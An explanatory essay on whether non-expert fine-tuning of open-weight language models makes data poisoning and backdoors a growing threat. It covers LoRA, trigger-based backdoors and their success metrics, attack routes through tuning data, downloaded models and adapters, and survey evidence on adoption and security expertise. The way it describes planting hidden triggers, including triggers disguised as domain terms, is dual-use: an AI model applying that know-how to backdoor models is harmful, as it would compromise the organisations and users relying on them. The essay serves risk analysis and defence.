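# Does fine-tuning of open-weight language models by non-experts make data poisoning and backdoors a growing threat?

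## Fine-tuning, poisoning and the argument that the threat is growing

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published these parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Fine-tuning is further training of such a model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model to draft discharge letters, and a law firm might fine-tune one to sort contracts. Each would use domain data, which is text from its own field or files.

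Organisations have ordinary reasons to fine-tune models themselves. *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on defending tuned models, mentions keeping sensitive data on the premises, direct control over how the model behaves, and the cost of hosted services at scale. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that cheap methods have also let more people fine-tune models, including individual developers. Some of these newcomers are non-expert organisations, with no staff dedicated to machine-learning security or AI safety. The worry is that an attacker can plant hidden behaviour in the models or data they use, and that nobody at those organisations will know to look for it.

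### How tuning works

The raw material is a set of pairs, each with a context *x* and a target *y*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give as examples an article with its summary, and a question in plain English with the matching database query. For each pair the model assigns a probability to every token of the target, given the context and the target tokens before it. The loss adds up how badly it did:

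L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the model gave the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss; at 0.9 it adds about 0.11. The software then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts all the trainable parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for each batch of pairs. With 3,200 pairs in batches of 32, one pass through the data takes 100 such steps. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tuned a model with batches of that size in a single pass, so a realistic tuning run can be short.

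Fine-tuning includes no check on who wrote a training pair or why, so an attacker's pair changes the parameters just as a legitimate one does.

Altering every parameter of a large model takes a lot of memory, and each new task leaves behind another full-size copy. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method of Hu and colleagues, avoids both. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ as it was and learns a correction beside it, so that an input *x* now produces

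h = W₀x + BAx

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*, with the rank *r* far smaller than either. B starts at zero, so tuning begins from precisely the base model's behaviour. The saving is a matter of counting: the correction has r(d + k) trainable numbers where the full matrix has dk. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 and mentions 4,096 as a typical matrix dimension. For a square matrix of that size, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in place of 16,777,216, or one in 256.

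With LoRA, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. They also cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training GPT-3 was still out of reach for a small firm, but later variants reduced memory use further. One of them, QLoRA, applies LoRA to a compressed base model. In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used QLoRA to tune models of up to 72 billion parameters in three to nine hours on at most four graphics cards.

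People can also distribute the thin matrices on their own, as a file called an adapter. Red Hat (2026), a software vendor that sells a platform for running such models, describes people sharing adapters on Hugging Face (the largest public site for models), bundling them into software containers and attaching them to proposed code changes. Red Hat has a commercial interest, but it is right that a few megabytes from a stranger can change what a model does and can be swapped in within moments.

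### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means putting chosen examples into training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, such as a word, phrase, style or situation. In one harmless experiment, Souly and colleagues continued training a model on ordinary text mixed with samples that switched from English to German after a certain string. The resulting model wrote in English as before until the string appeared, then continued in German.

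Three measurements describe how well this worked. The attack success rate is the share of outputs generated with the trigger in which the model switches language. Clean accuracy is the share generated without the trigger in which it does not switch. Near-trigger accuracy is the same measurement as clean accuracy, but with a string similar to the trigger added, since a backdoor that also responds to similar strings would soon attract attention. An attacker wants all three close to 100%. When the last two are high, ordinary testing easily misses the backdoor because the model behaves normally unless the tester happens to use the trigger.

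Early triggers were odd strings that a filter might catch. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish these from triggers that are a concept or a property of the whole sentence, such as its syntax. *SCOUT* tests triggers that read like legitimate terms from the model's field. These are more dangerous for a medical or legal model because a reviewer would expect to see such terms.

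Poisoning does not need a trigger. An attacker can shift a model's behaviour in general, and according to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), detectors often fail to catch this kind of poisoning. Training data can also bias a model without an attacker. Bowen and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model to edit a newspaper. It tries to collect balanced articles, but poor curation leaves it with a set that leans to one side on some issues, and the model becomes biased. Such cases may well outnumber attacks, but they are not evidence that attacks are increasing.

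### Three ways in, and some things that are not poisoning

Harm of this kind enters through what a model is built from, so it is a supply-side threat, and it can take three routes.

An organisation may fine-tune a model on data that an attacker has poisoned. The attacker does not control the training, so the poisoned examples have to get into the dataset, survive any cleaning, and work under whatever settings the organisation uses.

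The organisation may instead download a base model or adapter that already carries the backdoor. Fendley and colleagues call this model poisoning. The attacker is in a much stronger position here, since he runs the whole training process and can test the model before releasing it. But the victim still has to choose his model from among very many, and the backdoor has to survive the victim's own tuning. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, describes a hypothetical model tuned for the insurance business that scores well on safety benchmarks and misbehaves only on narrow triggers.

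The third route opens when an organisation publishes its tuned model. Others may then tune this derivative model again, merge it with another or compress it. If the model was poisoned without the organisation's knowledge, the organisation is now supplying a poisoned model to others. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that open-weight models tend to be modified by many actors, often in several jurisdictions, which gives any single actor more opportunities to introduce a backdoor and makes it harder to establish afterwards who was responsible. They also point out that nobody can recall the copies.

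Poisoned text can also enter earlier, during the original training on web text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) concludes that outsiders can get their text into such data at a practical scale. A base model poisoned this way would already be compromised when the organisation downloaded it. But it would reach the customers of an expert laboratory just as surely, so it adds little to the argument that fine-tuning by non-experts increases the threat.

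Writers on this subject often fold in three other attacks, which leave the model's parameters alone:

- Malicious code in model files. Some file formats can run a program when someone opens them. This is ordinary malware in an unusual wrapper, and a scanner can look for it. A learned backdoor is only a different set of numbers, and a file that contains nothing but numbers can carry it.
- Prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions into the text that a finished model receives.
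- Poisoned retrieval documents. Many applications fetch documents to help the model answer a question, and an attacker who can edit those documents can steer the answer. Despite the name, no training takes place.

NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, sorts these attacks by what the attacker controls. Poisoning requires control of the training data or the model itself, while prompt injection requires access to the model's input, either directly or through a document that the application will read. Evidence of prompt injection is therefore not evidence of poisoning. *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* (Verma and Patel), an article from the security company Trend Micro, describes backdoored models as a growing and under-recognised threat. Its case studies include malicious payloads found on a model registry, prompt injection and a hijacked software package. These are real problems,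 but none of them shows that anybody poisoned a model's training. The article also recommends the company's own product.

### The argument in five premises

OWASP argues in brief that open models and fine-tuning methods like LoRA "introduce new supply-chain risks", but the full argument about non-expert organisations needs more than this claim.

1. More non-expert organisations are tuning open-weight models.
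2. They tune on data that outsiders can influence.
3. A small number of poisoned examples is enough.
4. These organisations do not notice, either when the poison arrives or when the model is in use.
5. Attackers have reason to try.

The premises are not equally well supported. Experiments bear directly on the third, and Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant as the clean data grows. They are more guarded about the second. They consider it feasible to poison web text, partly on earlier evidence, and mention outside contractors as a possible way into tuning data, but add that the feasibility of attacks at that stage is less well studied. Many statements of the argument are weakest on this point. A hospital that tunes a model on its own letters gives an outsider very little opportunity to insert poisoned examples, however few an attack would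 take.

NIST's taxonomy can support either side of the argument. It describes poisoning of generative models as potentially practical, because poisoning a small portion of the data may be enough. Its earlier chapter on predictive systems describes poisoning as hard to carry out in the real world, because the attacker needs control over the training process. Both can be true, because a laboratory experiment begins with the poison already in the data, and getting it there may be most of the work for a real attacker. If so, an attacker needs either a strong reason to target a particular victim or a data source that many victims share, and also a reason to prefer poisoning to methods that already work, such as phishing and stolen passwords.

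The list of premises best fits attacks that poison the tuning data. If the attacker instead poisons a model that people download, the second premise becomes a claim about whose models people trust. The third hardly matters, because the attacker can use as many poisoned examples as they like. The argument depends instead on the claim that backdoors survive further tuning.

### What "growing" might mean

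Someone who calls the threat growing may mean that more models are exposed, that attacks have become cheaper or easier, that there are more incidents, or that the incidents do more harm. Evidence for one of these is often offered as evidence for another. Download counts, for example, are evidence of exposure. Bowen and colleagues ask whether poisoning is an increasing threat and answer by comparing 23 models of different sizes, of which the larger generally learned the planted behaviour faster. That finding is about ease of attack, and it would hold even if no attacker had ever tried. The evidence on ease is also mixed. Li and colleagues tested a range of attacks under common conditions and found no steady relation with model size, and some weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models lost their effect on modern ones.

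A simple product helps to keep the meanings apart. It is a bookkeeping device made for this purpose and comes from none of the works cited:

unnoticed backdoored models = N × s × a × w × u

*N* is the number of tuned models, *s* the share of them tuned on outside data, *a* the chance that that data contains poison, *w* the chance that the poison then works, and *u* the chance that a working backdoor goes unnoticed. Each chance is conditional on the steps before it. Every number in the table is invented.

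| Invented case | N | s | a | w | u | Unnoticed | Noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Three times the tuning | 30,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| The same, with better checks | 30,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| The same as row two, with cleaner data | 30,000 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

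Tuning triples in each of the last three rows, but the number of unnoticed backdoors rises in only one of them. With better checks the number stays the same, and with cleaner data it falls. The last column shows why incident reports can mislead. With better checks, the number of discovered backdoors rises twenty-one-fold while the number of unnoticed ones doesn't change, so an increase in reported incidents could mean that detection has improved. A lack of reported incidents is also ambiguous, because there may have been no attacks or nobody may have looked for them.

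Exposure is the first two factors, N × s. If attacks require fewer resources and attackers respond to that, *a* and *w* rise. The product doesn't include harm, which depends on what the model is allowed to do. The same backdoor matters more in a model that writes a bank's software than in one that drafts its newsletter. The averages also hide clustering. If 500 teams tune on one popular dataset, a single successful attack on it reaches all 500, so a small expected number can mean long periods with few incidents and an occasional year with many.

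## Counts and surveys of who fine-tunes open-weight models

The argument's first premise is that more non-expert organisations are tuning open-weight models. Most of the available figures help show whether more organisations are tuning models, but not whether those organisations lack expertise. The figures come from Hugging Face, which records every model published on its site, and from firms that have surveyed developers and executives about the models they use.

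### What people publish

Hugging Face (2026) reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* that the site had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models, and that both numbers had nearly doubled over the year. It also reported that users increasingly publish their own tuned models and adapters rather than only downloading other people's. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen family of models, has more derivative models than Google and Meta combined. Qwen alone has over 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is counted.

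Many derivative models involve no fine-tuning. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used the labels on 1.86 million models to draw family trees. One tree contains 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite model. Of the eighteen that descend directly from Granite, only five are fine-tunes. The other thirteen are quantisations, copies with the parameters rounded so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Across all 1.86 million models, they counted 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, or about one for every ten models. The true number must be higher, because a link exists only where the uploader named the parent.

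Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights, can pass on a backdoor that the parent model already had, but it involves no tuning data for an attacker to poison. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a fivefold rise in quantisation among downloaded models, against a 1.4-fold rise in parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the group of methods that includes LoRA. Of the ten most downloaded models in the final year of the data, four have names that mark them as repackaged, compressed or converted copies, and none is recognisably a model for medicine, law or another profession.

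Much of the activity does not involve language models. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the model with the most direct children is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. Longpre and colleagues date the first big influx of online groups and unaffiliated users to the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, another image generator. A hobbyist who publishes an adapter for a style of painting is a non-expert doing fine-tuning, but the adapter is poor evidence about fine-tuning by hospitals and law firms.

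### What people download

According to Hugging Face, independent developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, while industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. People cite this as evidence that model development has spread beyond the large laboratories. That is broadly true, but the size of the recent change is less clear. Longpre and colleagues, whose research the company credits for these trends, attribute 38.7% of downloads over the whole period to unaffiliated users, but only 33.8% for models released between August 2024 and August 2025. The share of international and online organisations was 11.3% over the whole period and 23.8% for those newer models. One of these organisations, lmstudio-community, which publishes compressed versions of other developers' models, alone had 16.4%.

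A more basic problem with using the 39% to support the first premise is that it measures whose models people download, not what they do with them afterwards. If a clinic downloads a stranger's adapter and uses it unchanged, the stranger's share rises even though the clinic has tuned nothing. An unaffiliated account may also belong to a skilled researcher working in the evenings rather than to a non-expert. The figure is better evidence about the second route of attack, through poisoned models and adapters, since it suggests that people now take more of their models from individuals they may know very little about.

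Downloads are also concentrated. Longpre and colleagues used a cut-off of 200 total downloads, which 851,000 of 1.88 million models on the site met. The remaining million or so accounted for 2.4% of downloads.

About 0.15% of the models on Hugging Face account for half of all downloads. This is based on the paper by Longpre and colleagues, which pooled the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and found that the resulting 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face attributes the same 49.6% to only the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, but this looks like a slip. The four people credited with the company's post also co-wrote the paper, so the two figures almost certainly come from the same calculation, which the paper describes in more detail. Even with the corrected figure, downloads are very concentrated, so the headline total of 2 million models greatly overstates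 how many are in real use. Popularity is also often brief. Hugging Face puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks.

Even a download is weak evidence of use. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, but automated software still distorted the results. They give the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose routine tests repeatedly download a small old model that hardly anyone uses. In several analyses, they therefore counted only downloads from a model's first year. These counts still do not distinguish a student's brief experiment from a bank's live system.

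### What the public record leaves out

It is impossible to tell from a repository whether an organisation uses the model, and often hard to tell who made it. About two-thirds of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had a model card, the page on which a developer describes a model and its uses. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Such phrases appeared only on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, which led Laufer and colleagues to suspect that tuning software writes them. This would fit with newcomers relying on a tool and writing no documentation themselves, although many experts neglect documentation too.

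Uploaders apply the "fine-tune" label themselves, and they can put it on an unchanged copy or leave it off a tuned model. Comparing a model's parameters with those of its supposed parent would expose the unchanged copies, but Laufer and colleagues worked from labels and model cards. Training data are also becoming harder to trace. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

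Public counts have their most serious gap among ordinary organisations, the ones this argument is about. A hospital that has tuned a model on its discharge letters has every reason to keep it private, and private models do not appear in public counts. Hugging Face reports that more than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts, but having an account does not show that a company has tuned a model. Public counts omit many models that people may use every day, while including a vast number that nobody uses. The rapid growth in these counts makes it likely that fine-tuning has increased, but surveys are needed to estimate how much of the increase took place inside ordinary organisations.

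### Surveys on the use of open-weight models

The largest recent survey, reported in SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their applications. SlashData, a market research firm, ran it in May 2026 with Mozilla, which advocates open AI. Of the respondents, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Among users of open models, 51% had them in live service, compared with 63% among users of closed models. About 40% of all respondents (51% of the 79%) therefore had an open model in live service. Mozilla describes the sample as more than 950 developers, probably referring to the 954 professionals on whom SlashData based its comparison of company sizes.

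The 79% includes developers who run a model exactly as Meta or Alibaba released it, and SlashData published no figure for fine-tuning. Among users of closed models, the share with a model in production rose from 54% at small businesses to 73% at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Among users of open models, it stayed between 53% and 57% across company sizes. Small firms therefore seem to put open models into production about as readily as large ones, as the first premise requires. SlashData infers that a lack of money or expertise can't be holding open models back, since large firms have more of both. That doesn't follow, because a large firm may have the expertise but prefer to pay for a hosted model.

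An earlier survey suggests the opposite about expertise. *Open source technology in the age of AI*, which McKinsey produced with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, reports answers from more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries as of the start of 2025. Respondents from 63% of organisations reported using an open model, and 76% expected their organisation to increase its use of open AI technology. But experienced AI developers were 40% more likely than their peers to use open AI technology, so growth in use may not come from novices. McKinsey's summary, like SlashData's, covers adoption but does not give the share who fine-tune models.

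*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) gives less favourable figures for open models. It was published by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, a developer of closed models. The report draws on a November 2025 survey, conducted with an outside research firm, of 495 decision-makers at American companies that already used AI. It found that companies bought 76% of their AI use cases from suppliers, up from 53% in 2024, and built the rest themselves. Open models' share of enterprise use fell from 19% to 11% over the same period. The report also names Anthropic as the market leader, with 40% of enterprise spending on language models. Menlo's stake in Anthropic is a good reason to want independent confirmation of these figures, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

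Even if the fall in open models' share from 19% to 11% is accurate, their use may still have grown. Tully and colleagues estimate that company spending on generative AI rose 3.2-fold that year, from $11.5 billion to $37 billion. If the use of language models grew at the same rate, the use of open ones rose by about 85%. This estimate is crude because the spending total covers much more than language models. But exposure depends on how many tuned models exist, and a falling share of a fast-growing market is weak evidence of whether that number is rising or falling.

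Open models' share of the market also depends on what is measured. Mozilla attributes about a third of real-world AI usage to open models, but only 4% of the revenue. The shares given by Tully and colleagues approximate money spent on access to models over the internet, so they may barely reflect organisations that run tuned models on their own computers. Usage figures can fluctuate sharply. *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, cites Mozilla as reporting that use of the most popular open-weight models rose by more than 90% in June 2026 alone. A popular release or a price cut could cause such a rise without anyone fine-tuning a model.

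Companies that buy AI tools instead of tuning their own models can still depend on fine-tuning. Tully and colleagues mention that Cursor, a programming tool, built its internal model on Qwen, so programmers at companies that subscribe to Cursor work with a derivative of an open-weight model. If this pattern is common, the number of organisations that tune models may fall while the number of people who depend on tuned models rises. The supplier probably knows more about machine learning than its customers do, but it is also a more attractive target than any of them, since one poisoned model would reach them all.

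### Surveys on fine-tuning itself

Very few published surveys report on tuning itself. The oldest compared here is the first edition of Menlo Ventures' report, *2023: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Ionita and Xiao, 2023). The venture capital firm Amplify Partners worked with Latent Space, a publication read by AI engineers, on *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025). *State of Agent Engineering* comes from LangChain, which sells software for building agents, programs in which a model works through several steps and uses tools. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), an academic study, examined agents that organisations had already deployed or were piloting.

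| Source | Sample | Each percentage is a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, 2023 | Over 450 executives in the US and Europe, published in November 2023 | Respondents whose companies had adopted AI | 19% fine-tune, 18% use adapters, 31% use retrieval |
| Yaron | Hundreds of engineers, published in June 2025 | Engineers working with AI | 41% fine-tune, 70% use retrieval |
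| *Measuring Agents in Production* | 86 systems, April to November 2025 | Deployed or pilot agents | 70% use models without tuning them |
| LangChain | 1,340 responses, November and December 2025 | Organisations | 57% do not fine-tune |
| Tully and colleagues, 2025 | 495 decision-makers in the US, November 2025 | No percentage given | Fine-tuning is "still niche" |

The 19% for 2023 and 41% for 2025 in the last column come from groups too different to show that fine-tuning doubled. Executives answered for whole companies in the first survey, while respondents to the second were people who build AI products for a living. LangChain's figure, which means at most 43% of organisations fine-tune, is skewed in a similar way. In its open survey, 63% of respondents worked in technology and only 6%, or about 80 people, worked in healthcare. Software firms fine-tune models more readily than most, so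 neither 41% nor 43% is a fair estimate for organisations in general.

The 2023 figures are also ambiguous because Tully and colleagues listed adapters separately from fine-tuning. The share of adopters who were tuning could have been anywhere from 19%, if everyone who used adapters also ticked fine-tuning, to 37%, if nobody did. The share may therefore have risen a lot by 2025 or not at all.

None of the published results separates tuning of open-weight models from tuning of closed ones. Some developers of closed models sell tuning as a service, keeping the parameters and running the training themselves. Tully and colleagues reported in 2023 that closed models made up more than 85% of those in production. The share of organisations that tune an open-weight model must therefore be smaller than the share that tune any model, but nobody has published the difference.

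Comparing one publisher's findings from different years is a better guide to change over time. Menlo Ventures gave a figure for fine-tuning of 19% in 2023, and two years later described it as a technique used mainly by the most advanced teams. Going into 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) found that 46% of its survey respondents preferred open models. Nearly 60% of the AI leaders it interviewed were interested in using open models more, or switching to them, once tuned versions roughly matched closed ones. Two years later, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) surveyed 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It reported a steady rise in the preference for closed models, and a move away from fine-tuning towards writing better prompts and sending different tasks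 to different models.

The publisher, a16z, also has an interest, because it has invested in OpenAI. It discloses the investment and says that it did not select the executives at random. The two series that suggest a decline therefore come from investors in the two leading sellers of closed models, and neither includes a percentage for fine-tuning in the later year. Their agreement is some evidence of a decline, but weaker evidence than if the sources were disinterested. Wang and colleagues add that startups frequently deploy tuned open models, which may well be right, but their survey did not cover startups.

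### Whether non-experts are the ones tuning

Executives who preferred closed models told Wang and colleagues that one reason was a shortage of AI talent in their own companies. This counts against the first premise. If organisations without expertise respond by paying to use a finished model, those most at risk from poisoned tuning data tend to avoid exposure to it.

The Uptime Institute's *Advances in fine-tuning reduce total volume of AI training* (2026) takes the opposite view. The institute, a research body for the data-centre industry, says organisations increasingly look for ways to adapt existing models, which saves them from having to employ machine-learning experts. The two claims compare adaptation with different alternatives. The Uptime Institute compares it with training a model from scratch, which takes far more skill. Most executives would otherwise type requests to a hosted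 model, which takes less skill. Cheap fine-tuning can therefore attract some non-experts while good hosted models draw others away, and neither source has counted either group.

Some people who fine-tune models may be experienced in software but new to AI. Among Yaron's respondents with at least ten years' experience in software, 45% had worked with AI for three years or less, and one in ten for less than a year. Such people might well run a competent tuning job while knowing little about how training data can go wrong. But Yaron did not publish this breakdown separately for the 41% who fine-tune, and short experience with AI is at best a rough proxy for ignorance of its security problems.

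### Prompting and retrieval as substitutes

Those who expect fine-tuning to remain rare argue that an organisation can often get what it wants from a general model by putting detailed instructions and a few worked examples in the prompt. If the model lacks facts, retrieval can supply them. Neither method needs tuning data that an attacker could poison. LangChain attributes the low uptake of fine-tuning to factors including the work of collecting and labelling data, the cost of hardware and the work of maintaining the tuned model.

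Maintenance may be the largest of these obstacles to fine-tuning. More than half of Yaron's respondents changed models at least once a month, and 17% did so weekly. A prompt and a folder of documents usually need only small changes to work with a new model, but an adapter fits only the base model it was trained on, so changing models means training a new one. In Wang and colleagues' survey of executives, 81% of companies were using or testing models from at least three families, which gave them another reason to avoid fine-tuning. Improvements in general models also make older tuned models look less worthwhile.

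By contrast, Forrester, a research and advisory firm, argued in 2026 that it was finally time to use fine-tuned models. It cited the usual reasons of cost and control over data, and added that smaller tuned models can work on devices with poor connections. It also cited cheaper and easier tools, including Nvidia's recent software for more efficient tuning and products such as Unsloth and Axolotl.

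Forrester supports this with examples from the past year. Thomson Reuters introduced a model called Thomson for legal, tax and regulatory work, and the legal AI company Harvey released one called Tenet. The insurer Travelers announced TravelersLLM to help with underwriting. Optimizely launched models for marketing, and the Indian technology company Tech Mahindra released Indus for Hindi and other languages. Meanwhile, Databricks stopped work on its general model DBRX because of the cost, and ServiceNow stopped updating its own in favour of other companies' models.

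Still, Forrester calls the pace of such releases "still a relative trickle across most enterprises", and it lists announcements without giving a count. The list is also weak evidence of fine-tuning by non-experts. Most of the companies on it are technology companies or large firms with big private collections of data, the kind Forrester expects to gain the most, rather than small organizations such as a clinic with one programmer. Forrester says they also tune on their own data, which would be harder for an outsider to reach than text from the web.

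Organisations can combine these methods. Among Yaron's respondents, 70% used retrieval and 41% fine-tuned, so at least 11% did both. A firm might fine-tune a small model to write in its house style and use retrieval to supply the facts. On the evidence up to 2026, though, most organisations try prompting and retrieval first, and large companies have probably moved further in that direction since 2023. The evidence for a rise in fine-tuning is stronger for startups, software suppliers and a few firms with unusual data.

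### Why the figures seem to clash

A hypothetical example shows how both sides can cite accurate numbers. Suppose 100 companies have 20 AI applications each, and 40 of the companies have tuned a model for one application. Then 40% of companies fine-tune, but only 2% of applications use a tuned model. A year later, each company has 40 applications, and 50 companies have one tuned model each. The share of companies that fine-tune has risen to 50% and the number of tuned models has risen from 40 to 50, but the share of applications that use one has fallen to 1.25%. If the tuned models are small and cheap to run, their share of spending will be even lower.

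The real figures differ in this way. SlashData's 79% is the share of developers who use any open model, possibly alongside a closed one. The 11% from Tully and colleagues is a share of enterprise use, approximated by spending. Yaron counted engineers, and *Measuring Agents in Production* counted systems. Someone could make fine-tuning look common by citing the figure for engineers, or rare by citing the one for spending. The threat argument depends on the number of tuned models in use, which is *N* in the simple product, and none of these percentages supplies it.

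A direct measurement would require asking a random sample of organisations, including small ones outside the technology industry, the same questions every year: whether anyone there has changed the parameters of an open-weight model in the past twelve months, how many of the resulting models are in use, and whether anyone on the staff is responsible for machine-learning security. The last question is essential because the claim that non-experts in particular are doing more of the tuning cannot be quantified without it.

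Some of the missing evidence could come from records that companies already hold. Cloud providers and tuning services could publish how many tuning jobs customers run each month. These figures would include private models, except those that organisations train on their own machines. Hugging Face could publish a monthly count of new fine-tunes whose parameters differ from the parent's. Laufer and colleagues have released a dataset with upload dates reliable from March 2022, so anyone could make a rougher monthly count of the models labelled as fine-tunes.

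## Interviews and surveys on practitioners' security knowledge

The argument assumes that organisations without expertise are easier to poison. Expertise could mean knowing how to train a model, how to protect a company's computers and accounts, or how people attack machine-learning systems. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning. Only 17.3% reported all three. A team of capable machine-learning engineers can therefore lack the expertise relevant to poisoning.

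Even 28.7% is probably too high for practitioners in general. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and Grosse and colleagues recruited some of them through online communities, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had never dealt with the topic or thought it irrelevant to their field.

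### Surveys from 2020 to 2023

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 28 organisations. The interviewers, who all worked at Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation. In some smaller organisations, one person held both roles. Only five of the 28 organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer about tools, and 22 of the other 25 organisations said they lacked the right ones. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, apparently by including the three government bodies.) Six organisations, all large or governmental, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

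Most of these organisations would count as non-expert here because they had nobody dedicated to machine-learning security, even though all had fairly mature machine-learning programmes, eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and ten were in cybersecurity. The sample left out startups and leaned towards security-conscious fields, so other organisations were probably no better prepared. If so, most organisations already lacked this expertise before today's newcomers began fine-tuning models. The newcomers increase the number of exposed organisations without necessarily lowering the average level of protection.

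Practitioners worried about attacks on machine learning even when they knew little about them. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt the organisation most, ten answers named poisoning and four named backdoors. Nobody chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, but the paper illustrates backdoors and supply-chain attacks with the same earlier study, so anyone worried about a poisoned download could have put it under backdoors. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning was prominent partly because of Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, which learned from users' messages and became abusive within a day. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" beside phishing and malware, and giving them lower priority may well have been right in 2020.

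Grosse and colleagues asked in their 2022 survey whether respondents had ever experienced a circumvention of an AI system. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had, but only five described something recognisable as an attack on machine learning, and only two of those attacks were poisoning. One respondent gave few details. The other described how data labellers at a partner company, who felt threatened by automation, stalled or sabotaged the labelling. This differs greatly from a hacker planting a secret trigger, but people outside the organisation did damage its models through the training data.

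Two cases among 139 people are too few to estimate a rate, and people can report only the attacks they noticed. Respondents who considered poisoning irrelevant most often said that outsiders could not reach their data. Others pointed to the nature of their application or doubted that anyone would bother. One said the training data came from clinical studies the organisation ran itself. Such answers may reflect a sound assessment of the risk rather than ignorance.

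For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues ran a larger survey of 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, excluding people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Nearly half (48.1%) fine-tuned third-party models, though this figure covers all kinds of models, and many respondents worked with small tables of data rather than text. 71.6% said that outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was public.

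A closed dataset can still contain material that an outsider wrote. Among respondents whose data was closed, 47.1% took none of it from public sources, but about 17% took more than half. Passwords and permissions protect a dataset once the organisation has it, but they don't remove examples that someone poisoned before then.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues also asked practitioners how easily they would detect an attack. Answers on a scale from 1 to 100 centred on 50, with quartiles near 25 and 75, and the researchers discarded the question as uninformative. Respondents may not have understood it, or they may have guessed. The survey therefore provides no evidence for or against the fourth premise, that organisations fail to notice poisoning.

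### How people vetted models in 2025 and 2026

In a more recent survey, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, 2026) questioned 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 developers whose public GitHub code uses Hugging Face models. Both groups answered in April and May 2026. They said how they verify the base model they work with, and could give more than one method.

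| Method of verifying a base model | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Tags and model cards on the platform | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| Reputation of the organisation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Reading the model card, the most popular method, offers the least protection against a deliberate attacker, because whoever uploads a poisoned model also writes its card. Checking publications and the developer's reputation is more useful, but only if the user's file is the original model and not someone else's altered copy. Inspecting the weights examines the file itself, but a person can't find a backdoor by reading billions of numbers, so the value of inspection depends on the tools available.

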